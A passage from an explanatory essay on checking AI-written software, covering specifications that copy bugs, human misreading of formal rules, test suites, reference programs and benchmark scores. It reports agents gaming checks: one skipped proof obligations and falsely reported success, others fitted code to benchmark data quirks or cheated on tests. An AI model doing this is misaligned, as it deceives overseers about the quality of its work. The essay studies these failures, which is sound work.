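HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The opening handshake doesn't use these keys, so it succeeded. The first encrypted message failed when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation written by other people. Testing the program against itself would have missed the bug, because both copies would have calculated the same wrong keys and been able to decrypt each other's messages.

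The FrodoKEM code had a similar fault. The scheme comes in several sizes, and the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The code met all its proof obligations and passed the official test examples for the smallest size, but the examples for the larger sizes exposed the bug.

The proofs for SSH and FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, not whether the output was correct. The FrodoKEM bug, which Philipp presents as a correct proof of a wrong specification, is therefore more exactly described as a case of a missing specification. A fuller specification that matched the standard would have caught the faults in both programs. But the agent would have written that specification too, with the same risk of a misreading as in the RISC-V interpreter.

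The agent also cheated while working on ML-KEM, another encryption scheme. When it could not prove some obligations, it used an instruction that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this. The agent later used a setting to mark many pieces of code as outside the scope of the proof. Philipp could not ban that setting because code that handles network connections needs it, so people still have to review where the agent uses it.

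In both cases, the agent had reduced what GNATprove had to prove, and GNATprove had not accepted a false proof. Lean's comparator guards against this, but only if people fix the statement in advance, and Philipp's agents wrote their own contracts.

### Specifications that copy the bug

When an AI system writes the specification after seeing the code, it may describe what the code does instead of what people wanted. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models each received a problem and a program, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. The verification tool Frama-C then tried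 to prove that the program met the specification.

A good specification should make the proof fail when the program is faulty. Suppose a program should return the largest of three numbers a, b and c but ignores c. A specification that requires only that the result be one of the three numbers is too weak to catch the fault. The program also passes if the model copies the fault into the specification, requiring the larger of a and b. The proof fails if the specification requires the result to be one of the three numbers and no smaller than any of them.

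| Model | Well-formed specifications for faulty programs | Faulty programs that passed | Specification copied the fault | Specification too weak | Correct programs that passed (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (16.9%) | 48 | 35 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 | 6 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 | 33 | 78 |

Few correct programs passed either, so even these fairly low rates can leave many faulty programs among those that pass. Suppose half the programs in a project are correct. With GPT-5.5, about 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones would pass, so roughly one in eight of the programs that passed would be faulty. With GPT-5.4-mini, it would be nearly four in ten. Neither result justifies releasing software that nobody has read.

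The rates also differ greatly between simple and complicated programs. For programs with no branches or loops, faulty code passed verification against 60 of 210 well-formed specifications. For those with nested loops, it passed against only 5 of 424, mainly because Frama-C could hardly prove anything about such programs, even correct ones. Stronger provers could therefore let more faulty programs through unless the specifications also improve.

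A specification that copies the code is easier to prove. One contest problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by a ring of cells at each step. A correct program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it put the same formula in the specification, and Frama-C proved it at once. When the model was also given the problem, it defined the number step by step, as in the problem, and Frama-C could not prove that the program's formula agreed with this definition. Across the three models, 341 of 1,500 specifications for correct programs passed when the models were given only the code, compared with 277 when they were given the problem too. A company that judges its specifications by how many lead to a successful proof will favour those that repeat the code.

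On a subset of 557 programs, an AI system's opinion that a program was correct was slightly better evidence than a valid proof from an unreliable specification. The opinions came from HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model reasons through a program in ordinary language before judging it. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of faulty ones. If half the programs are correct, about 93% of those it accepts are correct, compared with 87% for the proofs.

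Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and limited Frama-C to 30 seconds per proof, so newer models with more time would probably do better. But contest problems are unusually clear, and commercial requirements are easier to misread.

### What human readers miss

People are not reliable readers of specifications either. Siu, Leahy and Mann at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). Participants had to decide whether a set of formal rules would keep a simulated robot safe and let it win a simple game of capture the flag. They read the rules as formulas, near-English text or decision trees. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing between "valid" and "invalid" would be right half the time.

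The participants judged valid rules more accurately than invalid ones because they tended to approve the rules they saw. Wrongly approving a rule is the worse error in a review, since the purpose is to find faulty specifications. Participants who knew formal methods were particularly overconfident.

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested whether active practice, with or without feedback, would improve people's accuracy. Accuracy averaged 65%, and the groups that practised were not significantly more accurate than the group that didn't. Both studies used a logic for describing behaviour over time, which is harder to read than a condition on a sorted list, and the participants had not written the rules or worked with the robot. Engineers reviewing their own project might well do better. Even so, the earlier cost calculation's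 60% chance of finding a fault looks optimistic for an unaided reader.

Specialists also miss faults in short specifications. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a program that should find the elements two lists a and b have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled an AI-written specification "strong". It required the result to contain no duplicates and to satisfy

∀x (x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

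The specification requires everything in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require the result to contain every shared element. An empty list therefore always passes, as it did with the first sorting specification. Changing ⇒ to ⇔ fixes the specification.

Even the reference answers for tests of AI systems contain such mistakes. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, examined a specification from CLEVER, a collection of verified-programming tasks, for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. It has the form

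a = 0 ⇒ (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 ⇒ 2 · result / a = h))

The outer bracket should have closed after "result = 0". As written, the specification restricts the result only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999. Lean reports no error because the specification is well-formed, and someone reading it quickly may miss the mistake because all the expected parts are there.

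### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians have had a related argument about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI released a 166-page written proof and a Lean version on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 agents worked on the result for 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI proved that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can develop infinite speeds or similar breakdowns within a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it.

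People disagreed about whether this solved the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The institute's official description allows a proof of breakdown to use a smooth outside force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats the version without a force as the real Millennium Problem, and calls the forced version less interesting and probably much easier. Evidently, a theorem can match the official wording without giving many mathematicians what they wanted. In November, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of the unforced version, with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

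The formal statement of this problem is easy to get wrong. In January 2026, somebody claimed to have solved it, working from a public Lean statement. On Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, Tomas Skrivan remembered that statement as mostly AI-generated and thought it was wrong, partly because a solution's T was a real number. If T is how long the solution lasts, every solution would last only a finite time, whereas the problem asks about solutions that last forever.

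*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement matches the informal one. It cites *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), but that paper makes a different criticism of the Navier–Stokes work. It accepts that Lean shows the theorem to be correct but denies that Lean checks the written proof.

They illustrate the problem with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but this did not confirm the written argument.

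In OpenAI's work, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the written proof and the Lean code differ. One written lemma controls the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. The Lean code also replaces an estimate about pressure with a different one, proved by a different argument. Both Lean results are strong enough for the final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't claim it is wrong.

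OpenAI describes its Lean code as "formalizations of the results" in the paper. That description is fair for the main theorem but misleading for the lemmas, because a mathematician who borrows the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on something Lean never checked. For the same reason, OpenAI could publish the theorem without anyone reading the proof, but someone would have to review the 166 pages of explanation. An English translation of the Lean proof would also need review, because someone would have to compare it with the code.

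Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do so in every case. Their argument rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but specialists can still check the translation of one theorem.

### Testing a specification before trusting it

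Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. These range from a few example inputs and outputs to a complete formal description from which a tool can generate the program. Lahiri regards validating the specifications as the main difficulty, since only the user knows what they meant.

One remedy is to test the specification itself, which people can do before any program exists. They take inputs with known correct outputs and check that the specification accepts those outputs, then alter the outputs and check that it rejects the altered versions. The sorting specification that requires only ascending order fails this test, because it accepts outputs with missing items. These checks exposed the fault in the "strong" specification for common elements. In the same evaluation, the checks exposed five problems that human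 reviewers had missed. Three specifications had the wrong label, and two contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the right output. Tests of outputs can miss errors in the precondition. Nair and colleagues showed this by building a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition ruled out every input the program was supposed to handle. Any program would meet such a specification. Testers therefore have to check the precondition separately, as one of the tools in Hickey's design does. No one knows how often AI systems make this mistake.

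Tests of a specification can also go wrong. When Nair and colleagues ran four specification-writing systems on 189 tasks each, their software recorded 469 specifications as not passing. In 357 of those cases, the testing software itself had reported an error, so the result showed nothing about the specification.

People seem to judge examples much better than formulas. A system called TiCoder writes several candidate programs for a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs. For example, if the user wants the elements shared by (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3), it asks whether the answer should be (2, 2). By answering no, the user specifies that the result should not repeat items, without having to read any logic. Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.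 The study was small and used benchmark problems, and a question can help only if the candidate programs' outputs differ.

Tracing each part of a specification to a requirement also helps. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each request into individual requirements and write tests for each one. For "find the most frequent element", one requirement covers ties. If the specification accepts the wrong element in a tie, the failed test points to that requirement, and the model rewrites only the clause about ties. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to write new tests that the specification fails.

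On VERINA, a set of 189 tasks in Lean, this method raised the share of specifications that passed the benchmark's hidden tests from 59.0% to 86.6% with Claude Opus 4.5. Letting the model review and revise its own work raised it to 72.2%, and adding tests without tracing them to requirements raised it to 73.8%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model, adding tests without tracing lowered the share from 29.3% to 20.9%, while the full method raised it to 50.3%.

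The improvement is large, but even the best result leaves about one specification in seven wrong. The expected outputs for the method's own tests also came from a program written by a language model, so the tests could repeat that program's errors. Ye and colleagues avoided deriving specifications from the program's code, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk of copying a bug.

Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish a formal specification alongside the text of each standard. An agent implementing the standard would then have to prove that its code meets the official specification, and that proof would have failed for the swapped fields in SSH. Nobody has measured how many faults this would prevent. The nearest evidence comes from 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the text of network standards into a formal language for data formats, and a verified tool then generates the code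 that reads the data. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has produced verified code for 20 standard formats. The agents still had to interpret the English text, a step that an official formal specification would make unnecessary.

Philipp also suggests having several agents work separately from the same standard and comparing the results. This could expose a mistake that the agents don't all share. Neither proposal shows that a protocol keeps messages secret, because a program can follow an insecure standard exactly. Philipp wants to add a secrecy check using Tamarin, a tool that analyzes what an attacker could learn from a protocol.

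## Tests, reference programs and scores as partial specifications

Few programs have a formal specification, yet agents already work on ordinary software for days or weeks without anyone reading each change. Developers rely instead on partial specifications, which are automated checks that cover only some of what correctness requires. The main kinds are test suites, existing programs whose output the new program must match, and numerical scores that the agent tries to improve.

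### Passing tests that other people wrote

In March 2026, a programmer at the database company DoltHub had a team of AI agents replace the part of SQLite that stores data. SQLite is a small database built into most phones. The new part was to use a tree structure from DoltHub's own database. According to DoltHub's *A Week In Gas Town* (2026), his prompts were at most six sentences long. In them, he told the agents to plan the work, split it into tasks and make sure that SQLite's tests passed.

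SQLite's tests acted here as a conformance suite, a set of tests that every implementation of a standard or interface should pass. A public suite suits unattended work better than most tests because people wrote it before the agents started, so it can't contain the agents' misreadings.

But SQLite's tests don't measure how well the code is written. DoltHub (2026) reported in April that an experienced programmer who read the code complained of "evidence of abandoned attempts" and of parts that showed no grasp of the problem. The project's owner spent six hours getting the agents to address this feedback. After the release, he spent another week and about $2,000 in AI fees improving speed and correctness. He admits he doesn't know what problems the code was meant to solve, and says that knowing this is Claude's job.

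A test suite also covers only the situations it creates. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, gives the example of a shop with one item left. The program checks that the stock is above zero and then subtracts one. If two customers order at the same moment, both can pass the check before either subtraction, and the stock falls to −1. Tests with one customer at a time cannot reveal this error, so Eisele had to write a test that holds both customers at the critical point. He also notes that a shop that refused every order would obey the rule "stock never becomes negative".

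Testing a program against a general rule on thousands of random inputs can reach cases that nobody listed. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends this approach because a developer and a language model can both forget the same edge case. However, its sample rule for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The essay's two ordinary tests, which compare the output with a known answer, would catch that error.

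Agents' own tests are weaker evidence than a public suite. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write programs for the Zstandard compression format and scored them with hidden tests. He tried 26 instructions, such as to use random tests or Lean, with 80 runs of each at two levels of effort. At the higher level, the agents generally got their own tests to pass, but the tests were poor. To test a feature that uses four streams of data, for example, they would supply four identical streams, which can't reveal a bug that swaps them. Agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties. Giving no special instruction worked better than the average instruction.

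### Matching an existing program

Anthropic's C compiler shows how far agents can get with good tests and a reference program. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote the 100,000-line compiler from scratch in two weeks for just under $20,000. Whenever an agent finished a task, a script started it on another.

At first, each agent worked on a different failing test from existing compiler test suites. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that is one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

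Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If one file in 1,000 is causing the failure, halving the candidates each time finds it in about ten rounds. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

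The finished compiler builds a working Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most suites. It still relies on GCC to compile the code for one startup step on x86 processors, because its own output for that code is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Even with every optimization on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimization off, a difference that tests can't detect if they compare only the programs' output.

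Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks to block such changes. He warns that it's easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, "when this is ...". Others read the code afterwards, including Chris Lattner, the creator of the LLVM compiler tools, who was generally impressed (Willison, 2026). The agents worked with a great deal of autonomy, but the compiler was an experiment, and Carlini says it can't yet replace a real one.

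Matching a reference program also means copying its mistakes. The programmer Jeff Hage had an agent port a Ruby library to Bun, a system for running JavaScript. The new version kept producing 56 fewer rows of data than the old one, and the agent, which couldn't see the Ruby code, failed to work out why. Hage tried both versions by hand and found that the old one was wrongly saving components that a customer's settings had replaced. The comparison couldn't show which behaviour to keep, so Hage had to decide. He had the agent reproduce the bug, switched on by default, so that the two versions would match.

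### Improving a score

Developers can also give an agent a number to improve, such as a program's running time, and let it keep every change that helps. *Bespoke OLAP* (Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build database engines, each for one fixed set of queries. The system builds and checks the engines without human help, in minutes to hours. On a single processor thread, the engines ran about 11 times as fast as the popular database DuckDB on one benchmark and 45 times as fast on another.

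A speed score is only as reliable as the check on the program's answers. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an example that the computer scientist Ion Stoica gave at an AI conference in 2026. An agent had made a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it on request, about six times faster, and the new version passed the tests. But it no longer stored anything. The test data followed a pattern, so the program calculated the answers that the benchmark expected. If a benchmark always stored 2k under the key k, for example, a program could answer every request by doubling the key.

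Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps that can produce such a result. The requirement gap was that nobody had told the agent to store whatever values users supplied. The model gap was that the test data were predictable, while real users' data aren't. Closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other. Unpredictable test data would have caught this trick, but unless a test included a power cut, a database that kept everything in temporary memory could still pass and then lose it all when the power failed.

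Formal proof can protect the answers while agents pursue speed. Agents working on lean-zip, the verified compression library, had to restore its proof after every change before anyone could accept the change. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that it now compresses a 212-megabyte test collection in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a version in Rust. (It uses more memory, and some other libraries are faster still.)

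GenDB-V is a database system that AI agents wrote and formally verified, but the proof doesn't guarantee that its benchmark results are valid. Its paper reports speeds 22 to 61 times those of two other engines, DuckDB and Umbra. In Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), Thomas Neumann, one of Umbra's developers, explains why he was suspicious. The benchmark's queries read about 15 gigabytes of data, and his machine's memory delivers 54 gigabytes per second, so reading the data takes about 0.28 seconds. Umbra finishes in 0.54 seconds, so no engine that reads all the data could be even twice as fast.

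The agents had avoided most of the reading by preparing special data structures for individual queries in advance. GenDB-V also has a plainer mode without them, which was about three times as fast as its rivals. There Neumann found that the agents had written the habits of the benchmark's data generator into the code. The generator always puts customer k in row k − 1, and order number k in row

8 · ⌊k / 32⌋ + (k mod 32) − 1

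so the program could go straight to the right row. It checks every guess and falls back on a slow search if the guess is wrong, so its answers remain correct. But deleting a single record could shift the rows and make the whole method collapse into slow searches.

Jiale Lao, one of GenDB-V's developers, agreed with these observations in a reply. Lao defended fitting an engine to a customer's own data, but not to quirks in a data generator's output, and promised to restrict the agents accordingly. Because of the proof, a company that used GenDB-V on the wrong data would only get slow answers, whereas one that used Stoica's database would lose its data.

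### Why more attempts weaken a check

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1 bad attempt in 100. For a single bad attempt, that is a 1% risk. If an agent makes 100 independent bad attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The share of accepted work that is bad also depends on how hard the task is. Let g be the chance that an attempt is correct and ε the chance that the check accepts a bad one. If the check accepts every correct attempt and the agent stops at the first acceptance, the chance that the accepted result is bad is

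(1 − g) · ε / (g + (1 − g) · ε)

With ε = 1%, if an agent is right half the time, about 1% of its accepted results are bad. If it is right only once in 100 attempts, about half are bad. If the task is impossible, all of them are. A company that measured its check on easy tasks could therefore greatly overestimate how reliable accepted results are on hard ones.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that repeats one mistake keeps getting rejected, which lowers the risk that a wrong answer passes. But an agent that learns from each rejection can move towards whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers it fails to catch. Training adds the same kind of pressure and can teach models to please a grader. When the check gives a score, the agent keeps the version that scores highest, so it may select a trick. For example, if legitimate improvements can't exceed a factor of two, a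 version that scores a sixfold improvement is probably exploiting the check.

A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose it also misses 1 bad result in 100, independently of the first, and is run only once, on the agent's final result. The chance that a bad result gets through then falls from 63% to about 0.6%. If the agent can instead keep trying until a result passes both checks, the chance is back to 63% after 10,000 bad attempts.

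Repeated attempts at repair can make programs worse even when there is no test to exploit. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Mahon (2026) had language models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them without any outside signal. The models kept reporting bugs in correct programs, and damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. If each round repairs a share r of the faulty programs and damages a share d of the correct ones, the share of correct programs eventually settles at r / (r + d). With r = 10% and d = 20%, that is one third, whatever the share was at the start. Mahon also found that the models often ended up adding and removing the same changes forever.

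### How often agents game a check

Specification gaming means passing a check while defeating its purpose, as the agent that silenced its proof obligations did. Measured rates vary too much for any single figure to be useful. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then planted a test hack, marked as approved, in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code did not copy or remove the hack in any run.

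Mawer argues that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code. Both results fit this explanation, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. Zero cases in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, an agent doing 100 tasks would have a 78% chance of cheating at least once. No agent removed the hack in any run, which also matters because a weakened test keeps accepting bad work until somebody repairs it.

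Hidden tests can reveal a large gap between scores on visible examples and scores on unseen tests without showing how much of it is due to gaming. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems built agents for 25 tasks. Those that scored above 90 on the examples they could see averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Some failures came from solutions fitted to the examples, and others from programs that didn't run properly. Either way, a high score on the visible examples was almost no evidence that the work was good.

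Security repairs show the same weakness in a more realistic setting. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates, and they often added code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers varied how correct and complete the models' information was, so the rates might be higher if the information were always good. They still conclude that skilled engineers have to oversee such repairs.

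### Bugs that set off no alarm

A crash gives an automatic tool something to detect. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often one that nobody wrote down, and the program carries on normally. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reported a comparison of four ways to find such bugs with language models:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and tests its guesses.
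- In an informal correctness proof, the model argues step by step that the code obeys its rules, and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails.
- In assisted fuzzing, the model adds checks to the program, and a fuzzer tries to trigger them.
- In symbolic execution, a tool follows the program with unknowns in place of actual inputs and calculates which inputs would break a rule.

The test set contained 21 bugs that developers had already fixed, 17 of them in SQLite and the image library image-png. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, explains that the model saw only the unrepaired code. It had to submit an input for which the repaired and unrepaired versions gave different results, so the repaired program served as a reference. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs in each. Claude Mythos 5 found the following numbers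 of bugs:

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 (the tool confirmed 2) |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The model found far more bugs once it knew the rule, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do. The results therefore support writing important rules down, even where nobody intends to prove them. Agents can infer some rules themselves. In earlier work, Anthropic built an agent that inferred general rules from a program's comments and function names, then tested the code against them. This approach depends on the comments being right.

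Newer models did better at code review without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the bugs were already public, and *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) notes that newer models remember some of them. The 316 other bugs that turned up in old versions of the same projects are harder to dismiss. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127.

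Anthropic also searched current software and found serious faults in automatic checking tools. The Linux kernel has a verifier that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside it, with no person reading them. Claude found more than 100 cases in which the verifier's logic was unsound. In one, from 2020, the verifier relied on a certain memory address never being zero, even when a program compared only 32 bits of it. The last 32 bits of a nonzero 64-bit address can all be zero, so the verifier could approve a dangerous program. An attacker could have used this flaw to gain extra privileges on the computer.

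Claude also found several dozen gaps in the Rust compiler's safety checks. One, which had gone unnoticed for more than seven years, let a five-line program read memory it had already freed (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). Programmers are unlikely to hit such a gap by accident, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts to get code accepted is much more likely to.

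People still checked what Claude found. Carlini, who worked on the study, isn't a Rust expert, so he asked developers who know the language to check the five-line program before he reported it. He is holding back other candidates until someone has checked them, to avoid flooding the Rust project with poor reports.

### When partial checks have been enough

Partial specifications work best when the agent can't see all of them. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a program that finds patterns in text. The agent tuned the program heavily to a public benchmark until its developers warned it that they also had a hidden one. It then made its improvements general enough to do passably on the hidden benchmark, though not well enough to justify replacing an established program.

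A large volume of independent tests can replace routine code review, at least for human engineers. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, recalls a chip company where colleagues did not review code by default. When he left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were constantly generating and running tests on the work of roughly 20 designers. The company also employed about 20 test engineers, so much of the human effort had shifted from reading the work to trying to break it. An AI company that gave up review without a similar investment in testing would be copying only the easier part of this arrangement.

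Faults that the checks miss do less harm when changes can be undone. At the database company Cockroach Labs, coding agents with separate roles, including reviewer, handled over a million lines of code in five months. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) reports only seven reverts. That is encouraging, but the changes were reviewed before they merged, and reverts include only the faults that somebody noticed.

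The earlier calculation used invented figures in which 2% of results are wrong and a $60 review catches 60% of the errors. With those figures, review pays only if an uncaught error costs more than $5,000. Many website faults cost less than that if the owner notices them within an hour and restores the previous version. But restoring the previous version of Stoica's database would not recover data it had never stored.

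## Why some work has no formal definition of correctness

SQLite's tests leave out much of what its users need, but specialists with enough time could keep adding more. For other work, more time would not produce a complete definition of a correct result. People often say that such work needs "human judgment", a phrase that covers at least six conditions. Better tools can remove only some of these conditions.

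*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, offers a rough way to tell whether a task has a definition of correctness. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a program to check answers. If the task is well specified, any answer that passes one program also passes the other. Sorting whole numbers meets this standard, but "Put the members in order of name" does not, because one expert might file "de Gaulle" under D and the other under G. The guide advises rejecting tasks such as "make this game more fun".

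### Six conditions that people call judgment

Some tasks have a definition of correctness, but writing it or checking results against it takes too much work. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of finding one number in a particular table in each of a million PDF files, some of which contain the table only as an image. Every file has one right answer, but a person can confirm it only by opening the file and finding the number again. Tools can make such work practical, as they are doing for proofs about software. Wei points out that preparation also helps, since anyone with the answer key can mark a maths competition. Using a second language model to check the first is less certain to help, because it may be no more reliable than the first if checking is as hard as solving.

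Other results are easy to define but take years to appear. Two doctors could agree on how to check whether a treatment helps more patients survive ten years, but they would have to wait ten years for the answer. Researchers often measure an early sign instead, which can mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found in 1989 that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Better prediction can shorten the wait when researchers have already followed many similar cases to the end, but it helps much less with the first treatment of its kind.

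Some work is too dangerous to check by observing the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". One example is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The most direct test of a method meant for a system far more capable than people would be to build the system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer evidence, such as experts' opinion of the research, may not show whether the method works. Testing whether an AI can make money is easier, because a company can start with a virtual trading account.

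The wording of an open-textured standard, such as "take reasonable care", doesn't settle in advance how the standard applies to new cases. A tool can report how courts have applied the words so far, but somebody still has to decide a case unlike any of those. People can remove this uncertainty by replacing the standard with a rule. For example, a town can change "drive at a reasonable speed" to "drive at no more than 30 miles an hour", but it will then forbid some driving that was reasonable.

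Competent people may also disagree because their aims conflict. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients. A transplant would give Anna 12 more years of life and Ben 7, but Ben has waited five years and Anna only one. A formal rule could give each patient the score

years gained + w · years waited

Anna and Ben both need the same kidney, which goes to the patient with the higher score. Anna scores 12 + w and Ben scores 7 + 5w, where w is how much waiting ought to count, so Ben gets the kidney if w is above 1.25. Better tools can estimate the 12 and the 7 more accurately, but they can't determine what w ought to be. Once somebody has chosen w, a computer can check every allocation. A formal specification is still possible when people disagree about w, but the disagreement gives patients who lose a reason to ask who chose it.

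People may also find out what they want only when they see a result. A couple who ask an architect for an open kitchen may realize, on seeing the drawings, that they want a wall to hide the dishes. More questions beforehand might not have helped, because they had not yet formed the preference. Tools can help by making drafts easier to produce. TiCoder does this when it asks users about example outputs. Similarly, an AI system can draw 20 kitchens in the time an architect draws one, but the couple still have to look at the drawings before the builders start.

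Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks with a formula from information theory. Let X be the request and Y the right output. H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the output is before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. No model can exceed the ceiling

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and the gap below perfect reliability has two parts:

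1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

More information can close δᵣ, but nothing can close δᵤ, because it comes from subjective matters that have no fixed value. Suppose an assistant has to book one of four hotels, each equally likely to be the right one, and the request rules out two. The request has removed one of two bits of uncertainty, so R*, the share of uncertainty removed, is ½. The assistant can ask for the missing bit if it is the traveller's budget, but asking won't help if it depends on a taste the traveller hasn't formed. R* differs from the share of right answers. If the request had narrowed eight hotels to the same two, R* would be ⅔, but a guess would still be right only half the time.

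Majumdar says formal proofs have no gap, medical diagnosis has a gap that more information could close, and creative writing has a permanent gap. This usefully separates missing information from missing standards, but the formula has no term for effort, delay or danger. A proof that takes 20 person-years counts as fully verifiable, and a diagnostic gap counts as closable even if only an autopsy would settle the diagnosis.

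Work that depends on judgment can be the easiest to check. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes qualities that people judge directly from facts about the world, and predicts that facts will be harder to verify. Anyone can tell in seconds whether they find a joke funny, while finding out whether a drug works takes years. An advertising firm could keep a person in charge of approving slogans with almost no delay. So the lack of a formal definition doesn't by itself make human review a bottleneck.

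### Hart and the park

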